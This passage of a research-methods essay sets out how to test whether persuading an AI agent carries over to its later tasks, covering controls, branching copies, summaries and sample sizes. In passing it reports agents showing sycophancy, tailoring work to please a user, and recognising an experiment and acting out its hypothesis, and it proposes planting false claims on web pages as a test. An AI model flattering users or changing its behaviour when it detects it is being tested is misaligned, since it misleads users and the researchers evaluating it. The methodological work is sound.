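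People who haven't seen any results should therefore write a scoring key. For each pair of topic and task, they decide which choices, if any, a person with the view would favor. For the diabetes report, the key might count advice on diet and exercise as evidence of a belief in self-reliance, and advice on public health programs as evidence against it. Whoever applies the key should see the report and the pages the agent opened, but not the earlier conversation.

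The researcher also records measures without a direction, such as the number of searches, and adds tasks that test whether the agent gives way easily. For example, the researcher could plant a confident false claim on a web page and record whether the agent repeats it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept a question the same and varied what the model had done just before. Carry-over was larger for refusing and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for making up facts. A model that has just agreed with one speaker may likewise agree more readily with the next.

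As in the human research, the main outcome should be a total over many tasks, though for a slightly different reason. Suppose the new view shifts the score on each of 12 tasks by 0.1 standard deviations and the scores correlate with one another at .10. The total then shifts by 0.24 standard deviations, so the researcher needs about 280 conversations per group instead of the 1,600 that a single task would require. With people, this is a useful saving because each participant is expensive to recruit. But 280 conversations with 12 tasks each make 3,360 task runs per group, and with a model the researcher could remove the chance variation with fewer runs by repeating a single task. She should still use many tasks, because repeating the diabetes task ten thousand times would show only how the agent handles diabetes.

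### Copying and editing the subject

Researchers can do several things with a language model that they cannot do with people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) lists identical copies of one subject in every condition, a complete record of every input, and the chance to replay a history with one event changed. In the persuasion experiment, the researcher can save the conversation after the last argument and make as many copies as she needs. One copy answers the question about its stance, another researches diabetes, and a third fixes the sorting program, so no copy's work can influence another's. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) uses similar branches to study simulated people, asking identical users about the outcome and about possible confounding factors in separate copies of the conversation.

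The researcher can put the pretest question to a copy of the model, so the original never receives it and the four-group pretest design is unnecessary. Comparing groups is also simpler, because copies of a model, unlike people, don't differ before the experiment starts. Their outputs still vary, and the company that runs the model may update it without notice, so the researcher should run all the groups in a random order over the same period. She should also make sure her software doesn't reuse stored answers when a prompt is repeated, because she would then be counting the same answer many times.

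To stand in for a delay, the researcher runs the tasks on four kinds of copies:

1. The conversation is intact and the task follows immediately.
2. Twenty unrelated exchanges come between the conversation and the task.
3. The model's own summary replaces the conversation.
4. Nothing replaces the conversation, which the researcher has deleted.

The summary version imitates ordinary use. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), most agent software asks the model to summarize its progress when the context window is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95 percent, and then restarts from the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the summary is then the agent's only record of what it replaced, and that later steps treat anything in it as established. The agent could therefore come to treat a privacy argument as a fact about what the user wants. In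 the experiment, the researcher triggers the summary early, so it covers much less text than usual.

Deleting the conversation checks the experimental setup. Copies of the model whose conversation was deleted receive the same text as copies that never had one, so the two groups should behave alike. If they don't, a memory feature is probably passing information between runs.

The researcher can also vary the speaker's arguments and the model's recorded agreement separately. In some copies, she keeps the arguments but changes the model's "I agree" to "I don't agree". In others, she removes the arguments and keeps the agreement. If the diabetes reports depend on the arguments regardless of the reply, the presence of the arguments is enough to explain the effect. If the reports depend on the reply, the model's recorded position matters, as it would if a stated commitment guided later behavior.

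### Which results would mean what

Before the main runs, the researcher writes down which results would support transfer. For the unrelated tasks, call the average scores in the four groups T (toward the view), O (toward the opposite), N (neutral) and Z (none). Three quantities separate the explanations:

direction effect = (T − O) / 2

persuasion effect = (T + O) / 2 − N

conversation effect = N − Z

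The table shows invented scores, in standard deviations, for three simple cases. Positive scores lean toward self-reliance.

| What happened (invented data) | T | O | N | Z | Effect that isn't zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view transferred | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | Direction |
| Persuasion had the same effect whichever side it took | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Persuasion |
| Any conversation had the same effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Conversation |

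Only a direction effect is evidence that the view transferred. If T differs from Z by as much as N does, the experiment shows only that any earlier conversation changes later output, even if the difference is large and highly significant. Real results will probably mix all three effects, so the researcher has to estimate each one instead of only comparing T with Z.

If persuasion carries over, the results should also show several patterns that chance is unlikely to produce. The direction effect should be largest on matched tasks, smaller on neighboring ones and smallest on unrelated ones. It should be larger after strong arguments than after weak ones, and absent on the sorting program. It should also disappear if the researcher scores the diabetes reports with the key for an unconnected topic, such as missions to Mars.

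A direction effect could still have a cause other than a changed attitude. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that a researcher can't keep a model blind to the experimental condition, because the model infers a whole situation from whatever the prompt contains. In one study he describes, a model that read that a product cost \$8 instead of \$5 assumed that competitors' prices had changed as well. A model that has read a user's argument against privacy laws may infer that she dislikes government and write a diabetes report to suit her. That would be a real and perhaps unwelcome effect of the conversation, but the model would be adapting to its reader.

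To test for this, the researcher can have a different person request the report in half of the runs. If the direction effect occurs only when the persuader also asks for the report, the model was probably tailoring its work to the user. If the effect also occurs when someone else asks, tailoring is a less likely explanation.

The researcher should also state in the plan what would count as evidence against transfer. For example, she might decide that an effect under 0.1 standard deviations is too small to matter. If the 95 percent interval for the direction effect then lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, she can report that any transfer was too small to matter. If the interval includes both zero and 0.3, the result is inconclusive.

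Fixing all this and the details of the analysis in advance also guards against selective reporting. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of possible analyses multiplies with each choice. Twelve prompt wordings, three models, four randomness settings, two rules for repeating failed runs, two ways of reading the answers and seven measures give 4,032 possible analyses. If there were no real effect, about 200 of them would still be significant at the 5 percent level on average.

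### What a model can't supply

Lin accepts that repeated runs of one model in fresh conversations may be independent samples of what that model does with a given prompt. But the runs share the same parameters and training, so they cannot show how another model would respond. If a researcher analyzes a thousand runs as though they were a thousand participants, her confidence intervals will be too narrow for any conclusion beyond that model and that prompt.

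The same problem arises for prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit of analysis, so one set of 670 rows counts as 52 units. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou counted almost 198,000 trials, but these came from six models and ten sentences, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole model-sentence pairs.

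Each message and task should come in several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them. Lin cites a finding that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had appeared to hold.

A model also sacrifices nothing by acting, whereas the people who signed Hackenburg and colleagues' petitions at least gave up their email addresses. The researcher can limit an agent to ten searches, so that each search on diet leaves one fewer for public programs, but this forces a choice without making action a sacrifice. If a model's behavior follows its stated stance more closely than a person's does, the reason may be that the model doesn't face the usual obstacles, such as effort and forgetting, rather than that its attitude is stronger.

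A harder problem is that a model may recognize the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had models judge the lengths of lines after five scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer, as in Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task, but it conformed 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. On an equivalent task with invented symbols, it conformed 39.2 percent of the time. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models.

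The persuasion experiment should avoid psychological vocabulary and familiar textbook scenarios. It should also include a small extra group that is told in the prompt that the study tests whether persuasion carries over. If the direction effect appears only in that group, the model is probably acting out the hypothesis or treating it as an instruction. This problem is likely to grow, since *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that newer models recognized such experiments more often.

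Discarding the runs or models that recognize the study wouldn't solve the problem. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified a well-known trust game but failed to reproduce the human result, so recognition can evidently occur without driving the behavior. Conversely, gpt-oss-120B reproduced another result without identifying the study.

### How many runs, topics and models

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, an experiment needs about this many runs in each:

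n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5 percent level and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. In Jeong and colleagues' web research, the number of actions an agent took online had a standard deviation of 5.25 after a neutral conversation and 5.15 after a persuasive one. With a standard deviation of 5.2, detecting a difference of one action takes 16 × 5.2², or about 430 runs per group, and detecting a difference of half an action takes about 1,730.

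Jeong and colleagues found a difference of 1.7 actions, which about 140 runs per group would be enough to detect. Their experiment had enough runs, but the runs covered only five persuasive topics and five research questions.

Suppose that persuasion adds one action on average, but that the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of one action. With T topics and m runs per group on each, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

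√(1² / T + 2 × 5.2² / (T × m)).

An 80 percent chance of detecting one action requires a standard error of about 0.36.

| Topics | Runs per topic in each group | Total runs per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 22 | 440 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 22 | 660 | 0.34 |

With a single topic, increasing the runs from 430 to 10,000 barely helps, because the extra runs only measure that topic more precisely. Spreading 660 runs over 30 topics is enough, which is why the experiment starts with about that many. Tasks add a similar term to the formula, so the researcher also needs a good number of them.

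Psychologists call the error of ignoring this variation the fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers who commit it treat the items they happened to use as though no others existed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a version of this error in prompting studies, where researchers take one output as typical of everything a prompt would produce.

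The simplest sound analysis averages the direction effect within each topic and tests whether the mean of the 30 averages is greater than zero. According to Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, this kind of averaging is equivalent to a multilevel analysis when every unit has the same number of runs. When both topics and tasks vary, Lin prefers a model with crossed random effects, which estimates the variation due to each. For this experiment, that model should let the direction effect, as well as the average score, differ between topics and between tasks.

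Few experiments can include enough models for a multilevel analysis. Lin suggests that estimating the variation between models takes about 20 of them, and that results from fewer than five should be treated as describing only those models. A researcher with six models from different developers could report the direction effect for each and say how many agree, but she couldn't claim much about language models in general. Several versions from one company would add less evidence than the same number of models from different companies, because they probably share training methods and data.

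### What carries over from the human designs

| Element of the human design | Counterpart for a model | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages for and against a view | Conversations that differ only in direction | Carries over | It separates the view from the general effects of persuasion |
| Neutral control message | Several neutral conversations of equal length | Carries over if changed | One neutral text may have effects of its own |
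| Strong and weak arguments | Arguments pretested on copies of the model | Carries over if changed | Arguments that persuade people may not persuade the model |
| Random assignment of people | Random order of runs, with all groups in the same period | Carries over if changed | Copies start out identical, but providers update models |
| Four-group pretest design | A question to a copy that the researcher then discards | Does not | The original never sees the question |
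| Waiting days or weeks | Unrelated exchanges, a summary or deletion | Carries over if changed | Time alone does nothing to a model, but changes to its text do |
| Unrelated second study with a new experimenter | A later task from a different user | Carries over if changed | The model still has the first conversation but no longer has the persuader to please |
| Asking afterward whether people guessed the purpose | Prompts that do and don't name the study | Carries over if changed | A model may recognize a study without acting on it |
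| Matching the attitude question to the act | The same | Carries over | A mismatch lowers the correlation whoever answers |
| Adding up many acts | The same | Carries over | One task shows only how the model handles that task |
| Acts that cost the participant something | A limited budget of searches | Does not | The model gives up nothing of its own |
| A large sample of people | A sample of topics, tasks and models | Carries over if changed | More runs of one model reveal more about that model only |
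| Fixing the analysis in advance | The same, including prompts, settings and model versions | Carries over | Cheap runs make it easy to find a false positive |
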